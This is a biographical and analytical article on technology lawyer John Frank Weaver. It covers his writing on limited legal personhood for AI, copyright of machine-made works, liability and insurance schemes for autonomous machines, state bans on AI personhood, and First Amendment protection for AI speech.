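# John Frank Weaver: technology lawyer and writer on AI law

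## From real estate law to the law of robots, 2008 to 2012

John Frank Weaver is an American lawyer who has written since 2011 about how the law should treat robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He is licensed in Massachusetts and New Hampshire and works at McLane Middleton, a New England firm, where he handles commercial real estate and chairs the AI practice group. His writing consists of a blog, a 2012 article on Apple's voice assistant Siri, the book *Robots Are People Too*, articles for the online magazine Slate, and a column in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law. Much of it argues for limited legal personhood, which would give some AI systems a few defined rights and duties rather than the full set that people have. The phrase "nationally recognized voice" comes from *John F. Weaver*, McLane Middleton's biography of him, and is best read as the firm's description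 of one of its own directors. Most of the available information about his career comes from Weaver or the firm.

### Training and early practice

Weaver earned a B.A. from Georgetown University and taught middle-school and high-school students. In a 2018 interview, lawless.tech's *AI Lawyer John Weaver*, he said he had expected to burn out as a career teacher and thought he might work on education policy instead. As a test, he took a paralegal job at a big firm in Washington, planning to go to law school if he could handle it. As a student at Boston College Law School, he worked with the New Hampshire attorney general's office on litigation over school funding. He graduated in 2008, according to his Super Lawyers directory entry, *John Weaver*, and the school's magazine.

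He was first admitted to the bar in 2008 and received his Massachusetts licence in 2009. At McLane he began in the corporate department, working on land use and commercial lending, according to McLane Middleton's *John Weaver Appointed to Chair the Government Affairs Committee*, and later joined the energy, utilities and telecommunications group. In March 2012 he lectured New Hampshire property lawyers on telecommunications and utility leases, and in August on real estate in probate. Legal Talk Network's *John Weaver* lists him in February 2015 as an associate at Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, and McLane Middleton later announced that he was re-joining.

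In the 2018 interview, Weaver said that after graduating he discovered AI and autonomous technology "and switched lanes". He said the subject fascinated him because almost all law assumes that only human beings make decisions, and a self-driving car does not fit that assumption. In a profile titled *Ushering AI Into the Legal Field*, Ogilvie (2024) traces his interest to a New York Times article he read "just over a decade ago", which suggested that self-driving cars would be widely available by 2020. According to Ogilvie, he had practised only commercial real estate law until then.

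The two stories are broadly consistent, but neither is exact. Weaver's blog, Law of Robots, opened on 11 October 2011, more than twelve years before the profile. The firm's notices show that his earlier practice was wider than real estate; McLane Middleton's *McLane Attorney John Weaver Named to Manchester Union Leader's 40 Under Forty* (2013) adds education law. He never really changed fields, since he still does property work. The 2020 forecast does appear in his 2012 writing, though he credits it to Wired magazine there. The blog is better evidence of when his interest began, because he wrote it at the time.

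### Law of Robots

The blog can be identified as Weaver's because a later post, *Not Even Close to "Almost Human"* (2013), mentions "my forthcoming book, Robots Are People Too". Its first post describes an ordinary Thursday in the near future. A Google car drives you to work, where you read reports written by a program, and later you enjoy a novel and an album also written by programs. Weaver asks how much of the liability is yours if the car breaks a pedestrian's leg, and whose copyright you have infringed if you use pieces of the report, the novel and the music in an advertisement. Within months he had turned both questions into a law journal article.

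A corporation has no body or mind, but it can own land, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit, so lawyers call it a legal person. In another post of October 2011, Weaver discussed a classic definition from John Chipman Gray's *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909), which describes a person in the technical sense as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Under that definition, the law can treat a machine as a person without settling whether it thinks or feels. Weaver concluded that since we want robots that act independently to have clear obligations, we should make them legal persons to that extent. A Google car, for example, might become a legal person in narrow circumstances, such as when it hits a pedestrian.

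Weaver rested more of this argument on Gray's definition than it can support. The definition establishes what to call a thing once the law has given it duties, but not whether the law should give duties to a car that has an owner and a manufacturer who can pay. Justifying that step requires a case where putting the duty on the machine works better than putting it on a person or company responsible for it.

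*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), by the law professor Lawrence Solum, considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, the person who manages property for someone else's benefit. Solum named three developments that would have to come first, beginning with software able to buy and sell stock, and Weaver pointed out that the markets already used such software. Weaver worried about procedure. He asked whether a probate court would unplug the AI and appoint a human trustee if a beneficiary believed it had violated its duties, and whether the AI would get to defend itself. Solum's answer to who would pay was insurance, which might cost less for an AI than for a human. Solum also saw no reason to deter or punish an AI that ran a trust badly, but Weaver wrote that he could think of "a few reasons to deter AI a little bit", without naming them.

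Weaver's doubt is sound, provided the deterrence is aimed at people. Insurance compensates the beneficiary after a loss but does little by itself to prevent one. Solum seems right that a fine cannot deter a stock-trading program, but the program's maker and owner do respond to premiums and penalties. If the machine's personhood shields them, they have less financial reason to be careful.

He came back to Gray and Solum in February 2012, prompted by Samir Chopra and Lawrence White's book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Chopra had conceded that judges would need some creative stretching to fit artificial agents into the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on when one party may act for another. Weaver thought this far too generous. He expected courts to decide case by case and contradict one another, leaving a legislature to clear up "the wreckage", so he argued that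 legislatures should assign the elements of personhood first. His model for a federal statute was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened communications markets to competition while trying to limit clashes between telecommunications facilities and local rules. His model for state statutes was the corporation acts. Both are what one would expect from a corporate lawyer with a telecommunications practice, and they make the proposal sound much less exotic than the word "person" does.

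His reply to Solum in the same post is weaker. Solum had compared artificial agents to zombies, arguing that we can imagine a world where machines have every capacity we associate with human persons, but we lack the emotional responses and cultural sensibilities that would develop there. Weaver answered that zombies are fiction and AI is real, and pointed to Google's cars and to programs that write basketball reports. Neither has every human capacity, though, and Solum was talking about machines that do. Weaver's next piece began by separating these two subjects.

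### "Siri Is My Client"

Apple released the iPhone 4S, with Siri, in October 2011, the month the blog began. By December Weaver had written on the blog that one question had been on his to-do list since October: who gets the royalty if a musician samples one of Siri's answers in a hit single? He answered the question in *Siri Is My Client* (2012), published in the winter issue of the New Hampshire Bar Journal.

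The article begins by distinguishing strong AI from weak AI. Strong AI, which Weaver called "pure fiction" in 2012, matches or exceeds human intelligence and could handle any problem or social situation much as a person would. Weak AI recreates only elements of human intelligence, and people already used it constantly in Google searches, satellite navigation and video games. He placed Siri in a subclass he named "advanced weak AI", which works through human-like interaction instead of typed requests. He drew much the same distinction in a talk reported in BC Law Magazine's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be a Legal Person?* (2018), where he gave self-driving cars as an example of weak AI. The distinction lets him set aside the AI of films and ask how machines that nobody claims have minds affect existing law.

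The first of his two problems is copyright. Under the Copyright Act, ownership begins with the author, and the Supreme Court has described the author as the party who actually creates the work by putting an idea into fixed, tangible form. Now suppose someone plays with Siri until it produces an amusing phrase, records the phrase, runs it through pitch-correction software and has a hit. Weaver thought the creator of the song would probably own the new recording, but he found no settled law. He saw three possible claimants to Siri's sounds:

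- the artist who made the song from the sample
- the user who coaxed the phrase out of Siri, who may or may not be the artist
- Apple, which owns the source code

Earlier machine-made works had not raised this difficulty. When the composer David Cope released a CD of music by his program Emily Howell, he was the programmer, user and artist, having written the program and chosen the music it learned from. With a product that millions of people carry around, one person no longer fills all three roles.

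Ralph Clifford, a law professor at the University of Massachusetts, had proposed a different answer in 1995. At one end of the spectrum he described, people program and guide the machine, and the programmers own what it produces. At the other end, the machine creates with little or no further human involvement, developing its own rules from examples. That work falls into the public domain, because copyright requires originality and no human originated the expression. Clifford also ruled out the machine as owner, because he read "author" in the statute to mean a human.

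Weaver suspected that Clifford was mistaken about programs like Siri. He argued first that law abhors a vacuum and the public domain is a vacuum. This argument is weak because the public domain is a definite legal condition, in which everyone may copy. His second argument was that once money is involved, people will claim ownership "with compelling arguments". They no doubt will, but Clifford's point was that the arguments fail. Weaver's observation that Clifford had treated programmer, user and artist as one is much better and exposes a gap in the earlier analysis. Still, it only adds candidates, which does not help if none of the three originated the phrase. Weaver also wavered about how to classify Siri. He found its ability to improve with use "strikingly similar" to Clifford's self-teaching machine, then placed it at the end of the spectrum where a human owns the output.

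Weaver recommended a compromise, and he wanted Congress to enact it so that federal courts in different regions would not reach conflicting rulings. For mass-market AI, he argued that users and artists should own what they make with it, because they resemble a traditional author more than the programmer does and ownership would encourage them to create more. For private AI such as Emily Howell, the programmer should get a short copyright, "maybe 10 years", before the work enters the public domain. The ordinary term is the author's life plus 70 years, so this conceded a good deal to Clifford. In a footnote for readers who thought ten years too short, Weaver cited J.K. Rowling, whose fortune Forbes had put at about $1 billion seven years after Harry Potter first appeared, though she is far from a typical author.

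American courts have since agreed with Clifford about works that a machine makes alone. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) of the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and upheld the refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had credited solely to his program. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Weaver's question of which human owns the output remains partly open for two reasons. Thaler waived the claim that he was the author, and the artist Jason Allen was still asking a federal court in July 2026 to order registration of a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

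Weaver also predicted that programmers and investors would not develop creative machines without a prospect of return from copyright, which has held up badly. The Copyright Office has formally required a human author since 1973, yet companies found other ways to earn money from such programs, and by 2025 Millett could describe the use of AI to produce original work as "rapidly increasing across industries". Investors plainly did not wait for Congress to act, though this is not a clean test of the prediction, because a person who uses AI as a tool can still qualify as the author.

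The article's second problem is liability. Weaver begins with a driver in West Yorkshire who followed his satellite navigation onto a narrow cliffside path, blamed the device, and was convicted of careless driving. He then imagines a visitor to an unfamiliar city who is lost on the way to an appointment and asks Siri for the fastest route. Siri gives directions without mentioning that they lead through a high-crime area, and someone mugs him. Apple would reply that the visitor was himself negligent, so the case would depend on whether he behaved reasonably in trusting the directions. Weaver argues that the product's design affects the answer. Siri learns about its users to become more useful to them, and it answers in conversation. The better it does both, the more reasonable it becomes to rely on it, especially for people who know little about the subject. A company that designs a product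 to win users' trust therefore weakens its own defence that they should not have trusted it.

That argument is neat and would apply to any conversational assistant. But before weighing the visitor's conduct, a court would ask whether Apple had any duty to warn about crime on a route, and whether the mugger's own act breaks the chain of responsibility. Weaver addressed neither question and admitted that he had "no easy answer". He also did not invoke legal personhood, despite the title and what he had been writing on the blog.

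He was bolder about cars. He thought driver negligence might disappear as a legal category, as elevator-operator negligence did when the job disappeared. Legislators who wanted to keep drivers responsible could designate areas where the old standard still applied, and a driver entering one could either take over the driving or accept the risk of liability. In the conclusion, he returned to his own field, writing that towns that control development by limiting the number of employees at a property would have to rewrite their zoning ordinances once businesses needed few employees.

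New Hampshire Public Radio interviewed Weaver about the article for the programme Word of Mouth, in a segment titled *Siri v. Everyone Else*. His firm, McLane Middleton, announced the broadcast in *John Weaver Featured on New Hampshire Public Radio*, where it still described him only as a member of its energy, utilities and telecommunications group. By 2013 the firm listed artificial intelligence among his fields, along with telecommunications and education law.

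## The 2013 book Robots Are People Too

Praeger published Weaver's *Robots Are People Too* on 26 November 2013 as a 248-page hardback. Weaver had written about copyright and liability in 2012, and the book added childcare, zoning, policing and international law. The contents list and the publisher's description outline the book, and Weaver restated its main proposals in Slate in 2014 and to lawless.tech in 2018.

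Weaver arranged the nine chapters in three parts, each titled with a question based on one of the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under those laws, robots may not injure people, must obey them and must protect themselves. "May a Robot Hurt a Human Being?" introduces existing AI and then covers how to sue over it. "Must a Robot Obey Orders from a Human Being?" has chapters on a "Uniform Artificial Intelligence Act", robots with custody of a child or an adult, zoning, the Fourth Amendment and future United Nations conventions. "Will a Robot Protect Itself?" covers what a robot owns and whether AI can be good for us.

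A uniform act is a model statute that every state can adopt in the same words. On his blog, Weaver had left open whether Congress or the states should legislate. The chapter title suggests state legislation, though in 2014 he was still asking both to act.

The book's title began as a joke about Mitt Romney, who told a heckler while campaigning for president in 2011 that "corporations are people, my friend". Weaver made the joke in the title of his blog post of 20 February 2012, which predicted that in his next campaign "Mitt Romney Will Say Robots Are People Too". In the same post, Weaver responded to Chopra and Solum and called for legislatures, not courts, to assign personhood. The phrase describes the proposal poorly, because it sounds like a claim about robot minds, while Weaver wanted something closer to the legal status of a company.

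Reviews of the book were favorable. The publisher quotes a recommendation from Choice, a review magazine for academic libraries. getAbstract, which summarizes books for business readers, rates it 8 and mentions its "humorous riffs" on famous film robots. In 2014, Quartz reported Weaver's case for treating robots as insurable legal persons, and at least one later scholarly work on AI law lists the book among its references on legal personality. The quoted praise concerns the book's timeliness and range, not whether its liability scheme would work.

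### Laws that assume a human decision

The book's premise is that almost all law assumes only human beings make decisions. Weaver said this point had drawn him to the subject, and he described it in those terms in a February 2014 press release, which the New Hampshire radio programme Girard at Large (2014) reprinted when he appeared on it that June. He later told lawless.tech that lawyers expect to find a human driver behind a car accident, a human author behind a hit novel, and a human guardian making decisions for a child or a person with dementia. In *Not Even Close to "Almost Human"*, he quoted David Strickland, the head of the federal road safety agency, as saying that most of the agency's safety standards assume a human driver.

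The premise holds up well where a rule names a human role, such as driver or author, but it is much weaker for accidents. Courts have dealt for centuries with harm that no human decided on. When a dog bites a visitor or a boiler explodes, they look for a person who should pay, and they have never needed to make the dog or the boiler a legal person to do so. A self-driving car may make that person harder to find, but courts can still draw on existing law.

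Policing suits the premise better. Nine days before the book came out, Weaver wrote on the blog about the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. He drew on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against police who had put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. Weaver wrote that the Court had required a warrant, but it held only that attaching the tracker was a search. He was interested in a point that Justices Sotomayor and Alito made in separate opinions. Following someone for weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, and cheap tracking removes that limit. Weaver asked whether police could assign an AI drone to record anyone's every movement in public without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court relied on those two opinions when it held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's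 location history.

Weaver described a harder case in a January 2012 post. A police robot patrols a park for 1,000 days without incident. On day 1,001 it arrests someone who is reading on a bench and finds drugs in the person's bag. A human officer would have seen no grounds for suspicion, so a court would exclude the drugs if a human had made the arrest. Weaver imagined a prosecutor arguing that the robot's clean record shows it must have detected something people cannot. He feared that this argument would sound more convincing the longer the record was. He did not point out that 1,000 days without an arrest show only how seldom the robot makes arrests, not how often its arrests are justified.

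### Which rights, and for which machines

Weaver set out the content of limited legal personhood most fully in Slate (2014), soon after the Supreme Court recognised a religious freedom claim by corporations in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. He agreed that corporate personhood had gone too far but defended its origin. American law first gave personhood to banks, insurers, water companies and transport companies so that they could provide services the public needed, and he wanted to treat robots the same way. He proposed five rights and duties:

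- to make and perform contracts, so that a shopper cannot refuse to pay for groceries by claiming that the software had no power to order them
- to carry insurance
- to be liable in place of an owner or operator
- to be recognised as the creator of inventions and artistic works, with protection of perhaps ten years that the machine's inventor would hold
- to act as guardian of a child while the parent is out

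Most of these do not need personhood. By 2014 nearly every state had adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract for the people who use it, even if none of them reviewed the deal. A human babysitter looks after a child without becoming its legal guardian, and a robot babysitter could presumably do the same. Weaver had also changed his position on who should own creative work. In the Siri article he favored letting users and artists own what they made with a mass-market program, but in the 2014 version he gave the rights to the machine's inventor without explaining the change.

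Weaver left religious freedom off the list because it would not help a Google car drive better. In 2018 he said that personhood was mainly for "high functioning" weak AI, such as a robot trusted with an elderly person's welfare or a program that bargains on someone's behalf. Phone assistants would need it less. He was also wary of full rights. When Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia, Weaver (2017) warned in *What Exactly Does It Mean to Give a Robot Citizenship?* that a company able to make one robot citizen could make a million, and so control a million votes.

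That leaves insurance and liability, where personhood would make a real difference.

### Paying for accidents

As Weaver explained it to lawless.tech, using surgery as the example, the scheme has four steps:

1. A doctor who makes a mistake pays for it, and so does a manufacturer that designs or builds the machine badly. Existing law already covers this, and Weaver thought it sufficient for the Da Vinci surgical robot, which is not autonomous.
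2. If an autonomous machine injures someone while working as it should, and neither doctor nor manufacturer has made an error, the machine itself is liable. It is a legal person with its own insurance, which a separate entity maintains for that machine alone.
3. The victim can recover no more than the value of the policy.
4. A payment system modelled on workers' compensation could handle the claims. A victim would show an actual injury and reasonable proof that AI caused it, and would receive money sooner, but less of it than a court might award.

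Suppose an autonomous device causes an injury that costs the patient $500,000. The device is insured for $300,000, and no human is at fault. The patient recovers at most $300,000 and bears the remaining $200,000. Under the compensation system, the patient might receive even less, but sooner.

Whether that is harsh depends on the alternative. Under ordinary negligence law, a patient injured through no one's fault recovers nothing, so Weaver's scheme leaves the patient $300,000 better off. If manufacturers had to pay for every injury their autonomous devices cause, the patient would recover the full $500,000, which is $200,000 more than under the scheme. Weaver tends to compare his scheme with negligence law, while his critics tend to compare it with full manufacturer liability.

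The scheme also depends heavily on the finding that no human was at fault. If the patient can prove a design error, the manufacturer owes the full $500,000. Weaver acknowledged that the technical nature of these devices might make it harder to recover damages, and he offered the compensation system as a remedy. But the system only makes it easier to prove that the machine caused the injury, and proving that its maker designed it badly would be as hard as before. He also did not say whether a patient who accepts the quick payment gives up the right to sue the manufacturer, as injured workers generally give up the right to sue their employers.

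### Personhood as a liability shield

Opponents of AI personhood argue that companies would use it to escape responsibility. Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio state representative, gave that reason for his bill to ban AI personhood, as Kaste (2026) reported in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*. The 2018 version of Weaver's scheme partly answers the objection, because doctors and manufacturers still pay for their own mistakes.

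The 2014 version is much easier to criticize. In Slate, Weaver compared the owner of an autonomous drone to a bystander who did nothing to cause an accident. The comparison fails because the owner chose to send the drone out and profits from its work. Employers already pay for accidents that their employees carelessly cause on the job, even when the employers did nothing wrong. Under Weaver's rule, a retailer that replaced its delivery drivers with drones would no longer have that responsibility, and a victim could collect only from the drone's insurance. Weaver did want the drone to count as the retailer's agent when it makes contracts, and it is hard to see why the retailer should be responsible for the drone's contracts but not its accidents.

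A similar problem involving human drivers reached New York's highest court in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian severely injured by one of the cabs tried to reach the owner's personal assets. The court rejected the claim as pleaded and said that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should fix it. Weaver's autonomous car would resemble a taxi company with one cab. Its victims would depend on the compulsory policy for compensation, and Weaver did not propose an amount for that policy in either restatement.

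Weaver answers the worry about victims by saying that the insurance gives them someone to claim against and probably pays faster than a lawsuit. He also wanted legislation to impose fiduciary duties (duties to put another's interests first) on more of the parties who design AI. But he focused mostly on owners. After touring a robot maker in Amherst, New Hampshire, in November 2011, he wrote on the blog that a dominant manufacturer would use standard contracts to push liability onto small shopkeepers. His example was a robot that puts peanut butter in the basket of a customer with a peanut allergy, and his concern was for the shopkeeper who would have to pay. The publisher's description similarly calls for laws to protect the companies that make robots and the people who buy and use them, and does not mention bystanders.

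A compensation fund can work without making the machine a person. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin* describes Rabin's proposal for such a fund for highly automated vehicles. A federal programme would pay for bodily injuries up to set limits, whoever was at fault, unless the owner's own negligence caused them. Like Weaver's system, it gives up larger court awards for more certain payment. Unlike Weaver's system, it would be financed by levies on manufacturers, so a maker whose cars hurt more people could be charged more. Rabin's version seems clearly better for victims, and it removes the main practical reason for personhood in Weaver's scheme.

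There is now a stronger argument for AI personhood than the ones Weaver made. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who have argued that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts before the law can hold them accountable. An AI agent that pursues its own goals needs money and computing power, so a court could influence it by threatening to take them away. This would not work on Weaver's delivery drones, which had nothing they could care about losing. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour, and concludes that today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

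### State laws against AI personhood

Weaver wanted legislatures to decide whether AI could be a legal person before the courts did. Four states have since passed laws denying AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. By September 2026, legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states, according to AI Frontiers.

The first of these laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces it to Representative Tammy Nichols, who warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" and does not affect existing companies. Tennessee's law, which took effect as a public chapter on 28 April 2026, covers only machines.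 The bill tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. Its sponsors cited robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

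These bans also cover limited personhood. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons "other than an individual", which covers corporate personhood, Weaver's model. Missouri's *HB 1746* would rule out "any form of legal personhood". Claggett's Ohio bill would stop AI from owning property or serving as a corporate officer. Lawrence Solum, whose 1992 article Weaver had discussed on his blog, told Kaste that the law could recognise AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" tomorrow if someone wanted. In four states, the legislature would have to repeal or amend a statute before the law could do so.

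Oklahoma's House passed one of these bills by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The same article found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 excluded categories and definitions copied from Utah's law. The states are thus getting something like a uniform act on AI personhood, but its content is the opposite of what Weaver had in mind. However, Trau (2026) reported in November that Ohio's legislators were likely to miss their December deadline, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill that would deny AI personhood and prevent anyone from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, James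 (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

For now the enacted laws change little, because no American court treats an AI system as a legal person. They also allow much of what Weaver wanted. A state that denies personhood to a delivery robot can still require insurance for it and set up a compensation fund. The owner can also place each robot in a separate company with a single policy, as the New York taxi owner did with his cabs.

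## Articles for Slate and the column in The Journal

Weaver wrote for a wider audience in Slate, including its Future Tense project with Arizona State University and the think tank New America. Slate's author page, *Recently by John Frank Weaver*, credits him with 23 pieces. He had written more than half of them by the end of 2014, about a year after the book came out, and later published one each in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Many address a narrow practical question, such as whether the federal aviation agency had authority over drones, whether police need a warrant for a self-driving car's data, or who is responsible when a Twitter bot makes a threat. The 2020 piece is about companion robots that try to sell things to people who consider them family. The latest, "What Lawyer Would Represent an A.I. in Court? Me," appeared in July 2022, ten years after he had called Siri his client.

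### Robots and corporations

Weaver based his 2014 list of five rights and duties for robots on a comparison with corporations, which became legal persons so that they could be useful. In Slate he also argued that people will deal with robots much as they deal with each other, for example by talking to their cars and taking parcels from drones, so the law should treat both kinds of dealings alike.

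The point about dealings is weak, because people also buy drinks from vending machines, and the law treats the machine's operator as the seller. Usefulness is a better reason, but only if personhood is what makes the thing useful. Personhood clearly makes a bank useful, because its shareholders change constantly and it needs to hold property and enforce loans regardless of who owns the shares. A delivery drone has an owner who can already do both.

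The legal scholar Roger Michalski gives the comparison some support from the history of lawsuits. Someone harmed by a robot must sue its owner, because a robot is property. Corporations were once tied to their human owners in a similar way for many procedural purposes, until courts and legislators began to treat them as parties in their own right. Courts and legislators could make the same change for robots, though the history does not show that they should.

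Weaver also used corporations to show where robot rights should stop. Citizens can vote, serve on a jury and hold office, but corporations cannot, so he worried about a company that could manufacture citizens. He considered what else would follow if Sophia's Saudi citizenship had legal force. The robot's maker, Hanson Robotics, might have to pay Sophia and let it travel. In the United States, the ban on slavery would prevent anyone from owning a robot citizen, but a robot without sentience could not run its own life and might need a guardian. Weaver asked what would happen if the guardian sided with the robot against Hanson.

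Part of this depends on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which grants many of its rights to "everyone". But the declaration's first article refers to "all human beings", so citizenship would not obviously bring a robot under the declaration. Weaver admitted that the scenario might be far-fetched. He told lawless.tech that he did not expect robots to make a legitimate claim to civil rights during his career. He thought it more likely that people who saw their robots as friends would lobby for minimum standards of care, much as campaigners do for animals.

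### Regulating early

In *We need to pass legislation on artificial intelligence early and often*, Weaver (2014) used the Industrial Revolution to argue for early legislation on AI. The new technology made a large American middle class possible, but he credited much of that class's prosperity to minimum wages, child labor laws, union protections and workplace safety rules. Those laws took 100 years, and he thought legislators would not have that long to respond to AI. Matthew Scherer's law journal article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites the piece in a footnote.

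By 2018 Weaver was also arguing that a young industry is easier to regulate than a mature one because it has less power. He compared tobacco with daily fantasy sports, in which people pay to enter contests based on real athletes' statistics. New York took action against the two largest fantasy sports companies in 2015, and they agreed to terms within a year. Tobacco companies defeated federal regulation in the Supreme Court in 2000, kept Congress from regulating them until 2009 and then challenged the new statute in court.

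The fantasy sports example is weaker than it looks. New York had threatened to shut down fantasy sports companies under its gambling laws, and in 2016 it passed a statute that made their contests legal. The companies had good reason to accept regulation in exchange for legal status, but an AI developer that is already free to operate gets no such benefit from a new rule.

Legislating early also has risks. Martin Skladany writes in *Adaptive AI Laws* that a legislature that acts too soon may discourage discovery, while one that waits may face both the harm and a new set of billionaires ready to capture the regulators. A reply to Weaver on Robohub favored existing law, such as product liability and contract, unless a cost-benefit analysis showed a clear need for restraints. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws passed in fear of a new technology protect established companies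 and replace old principles with brittle rules.

Weaver's answer was to "regulate early, and we'll fix it as we go". He expected that either developers would build with the rules in mind, or the rules would prove wrong and Washington would change them. He was too confident that Washington would do so. Congress has never overhauled the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he had once held up as a model for AI legislation. If Dickinson is right about established companies, they will also lobby to keep bad rules that suit them.

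In his column, *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018), Weaver reviewed a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI. Its definition of AI was so broad that he thought a good lawyer could make a Magic 8 Ball fit. But the bill let the committee revise the definition, and Weaver wanted a future AI regulatory agency to be able to do the same with the definition in its own statute. That would be much faster than waiting for Congress, though the agency would be setting the limits of its own authority. Weaver also asked for programmers and lawyers among the committee's voting members, adding in a footnote, "Of course, I am biased." The bill never became law.

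### The First Amendment and AI speech

Weaver first argued in Slate in May 2014 that the First Amendment should protect robots. He returned to the subject in January 2018, when Americans were still learning how Russia had used Twitter bots during the 2016 election. Weaver (2018), in *Why Robots Deserve Free Speech Rights*, defines AI speech as speech that a machine or program creates without direct human supervision or control. Twitter and Facebook could ban bots whenever they liked, since the amendment restrains only government. For laws against AI speech, he saw four possible models:

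1. AI speech has no protection, and government can ban it at will.
2. AI speech is always the programmer's speech, because a human wrote the code.
3. AI speech has protection only when it represents what the programmer would say.
4. AI speech has the same protection as human speech.

Weaver objected to the model that gives bot speech no protection because he thought nobody could police hundreds of millions of accounts. He also agreed with the Columbia law professor Tim Wu that the First Amendment is mainly concerned with listeners, and argued that a ban on bots would hurt people who find their output interesting or useful.

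He argued that AI speech is not always the programmer's, because programs produce things their programmers never meant. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users it interacted with, began making racist and anti-Semitic statements, and was offline in less than 24 hours. In 2015, Amsterdam police questioned a man whose bot had assembled a death threat from random pieces of his tweets.

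Protecting only speech that matches a programmer's views would deal with those cases, but Weaver thought courts could rarely apply the test. The programmers of Twitter bots are often anonymous, and Alexa has many programmers. He asked whether a judge would have to compare Alexa's answers with the notes from Amazon's board meetings.

Weaver supported the remaining option, equal protection, with the text of the amendment. It forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and he noted that it does not specifically limit this freedom to people.

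Weaver too quickly dismissed the programmer's claim to free speech rights. Microsoft did not intend the tweets its chatbot Tay posted, but a speaker can have rights in words it did not write. A newspaper prints letters it disagrees with, and the First Amendment protects its decision to print them. Microsoft likewise chose to put Tay online. Amazon took a similar position in 2017, when it resisted a police demand for data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. Weaver thought Amazon's phrase "Alexa's decision" suggested that Alexa might have rights, but Amazon called the output "Amazon's First Amendment-protected speech" in the same motion. The suspect then agreed to hand over the data, so the court never ruled on the question.

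The text does not settle much either. The words about speech do not mention any speakers, so the lack of any reference to humans is not evidence that machines are included.

The argument from listeners is much stronger, and it does not depend on machines having rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign publishers. A ban on Russian bots could violate listeners' rights in the same way. Weaver's subtitle, "It's not about protecting them. It's about protecting us", therefore describes his case better than his title does.

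Weaver was more careful when writing for businesses. In *Applying the First Amendment to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he warned companies using expressive AI that courts might adopt a narrower view. One federal court has since been sceptical in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide and the company invoked the First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Weaver had assumed that a program's words are speech, and the argument from listeners' rights depends on a court agreeing.

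### "Everything Is Not Terminator"

The Journal began in 2018 and comes out six times a year, with Steven Meyerowitz as editor-in-chief. vLex's *RAIL* (2018), an index of the journal's first volume, lists six of Weaver's columns. Weaver was one of ten members of the board of editors in 2018, and *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law* (2021) still listed him as a member.

The column takes its title from the films in which machines try to wipe out humanity. Weaver told lawless.tech that apocalyptic AI was "not realistic now" and that Elon Musk's fear of it was "overblown", though not entirely illogical. He favored rules on safety and testing that would not necessarily limit what developers could test. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. His view was also in tension with his argument for early regulation. If governments must act before an industry is strong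 enough to resist them, they have little reason to wait just because a catastrophe is distant.

Most of the columns concern problems that AI was already causing. In the last issue of 2018, Weaver applied his theory of free speech to a real bill.

### California's bot bill

The original version of California's Senate Bill 1001 prohibited using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, whatever the purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, urged the bill's sponsor to withdraw it on First Amendment grounds. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, agreed that a court would probably reject that version because it covered even jokes and art projects. He supported the amended bill, which applied only to people who knowingly deceive someone with a bot to sell something or influence a vote, and which let them avoid liability by disclosing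 the bot.

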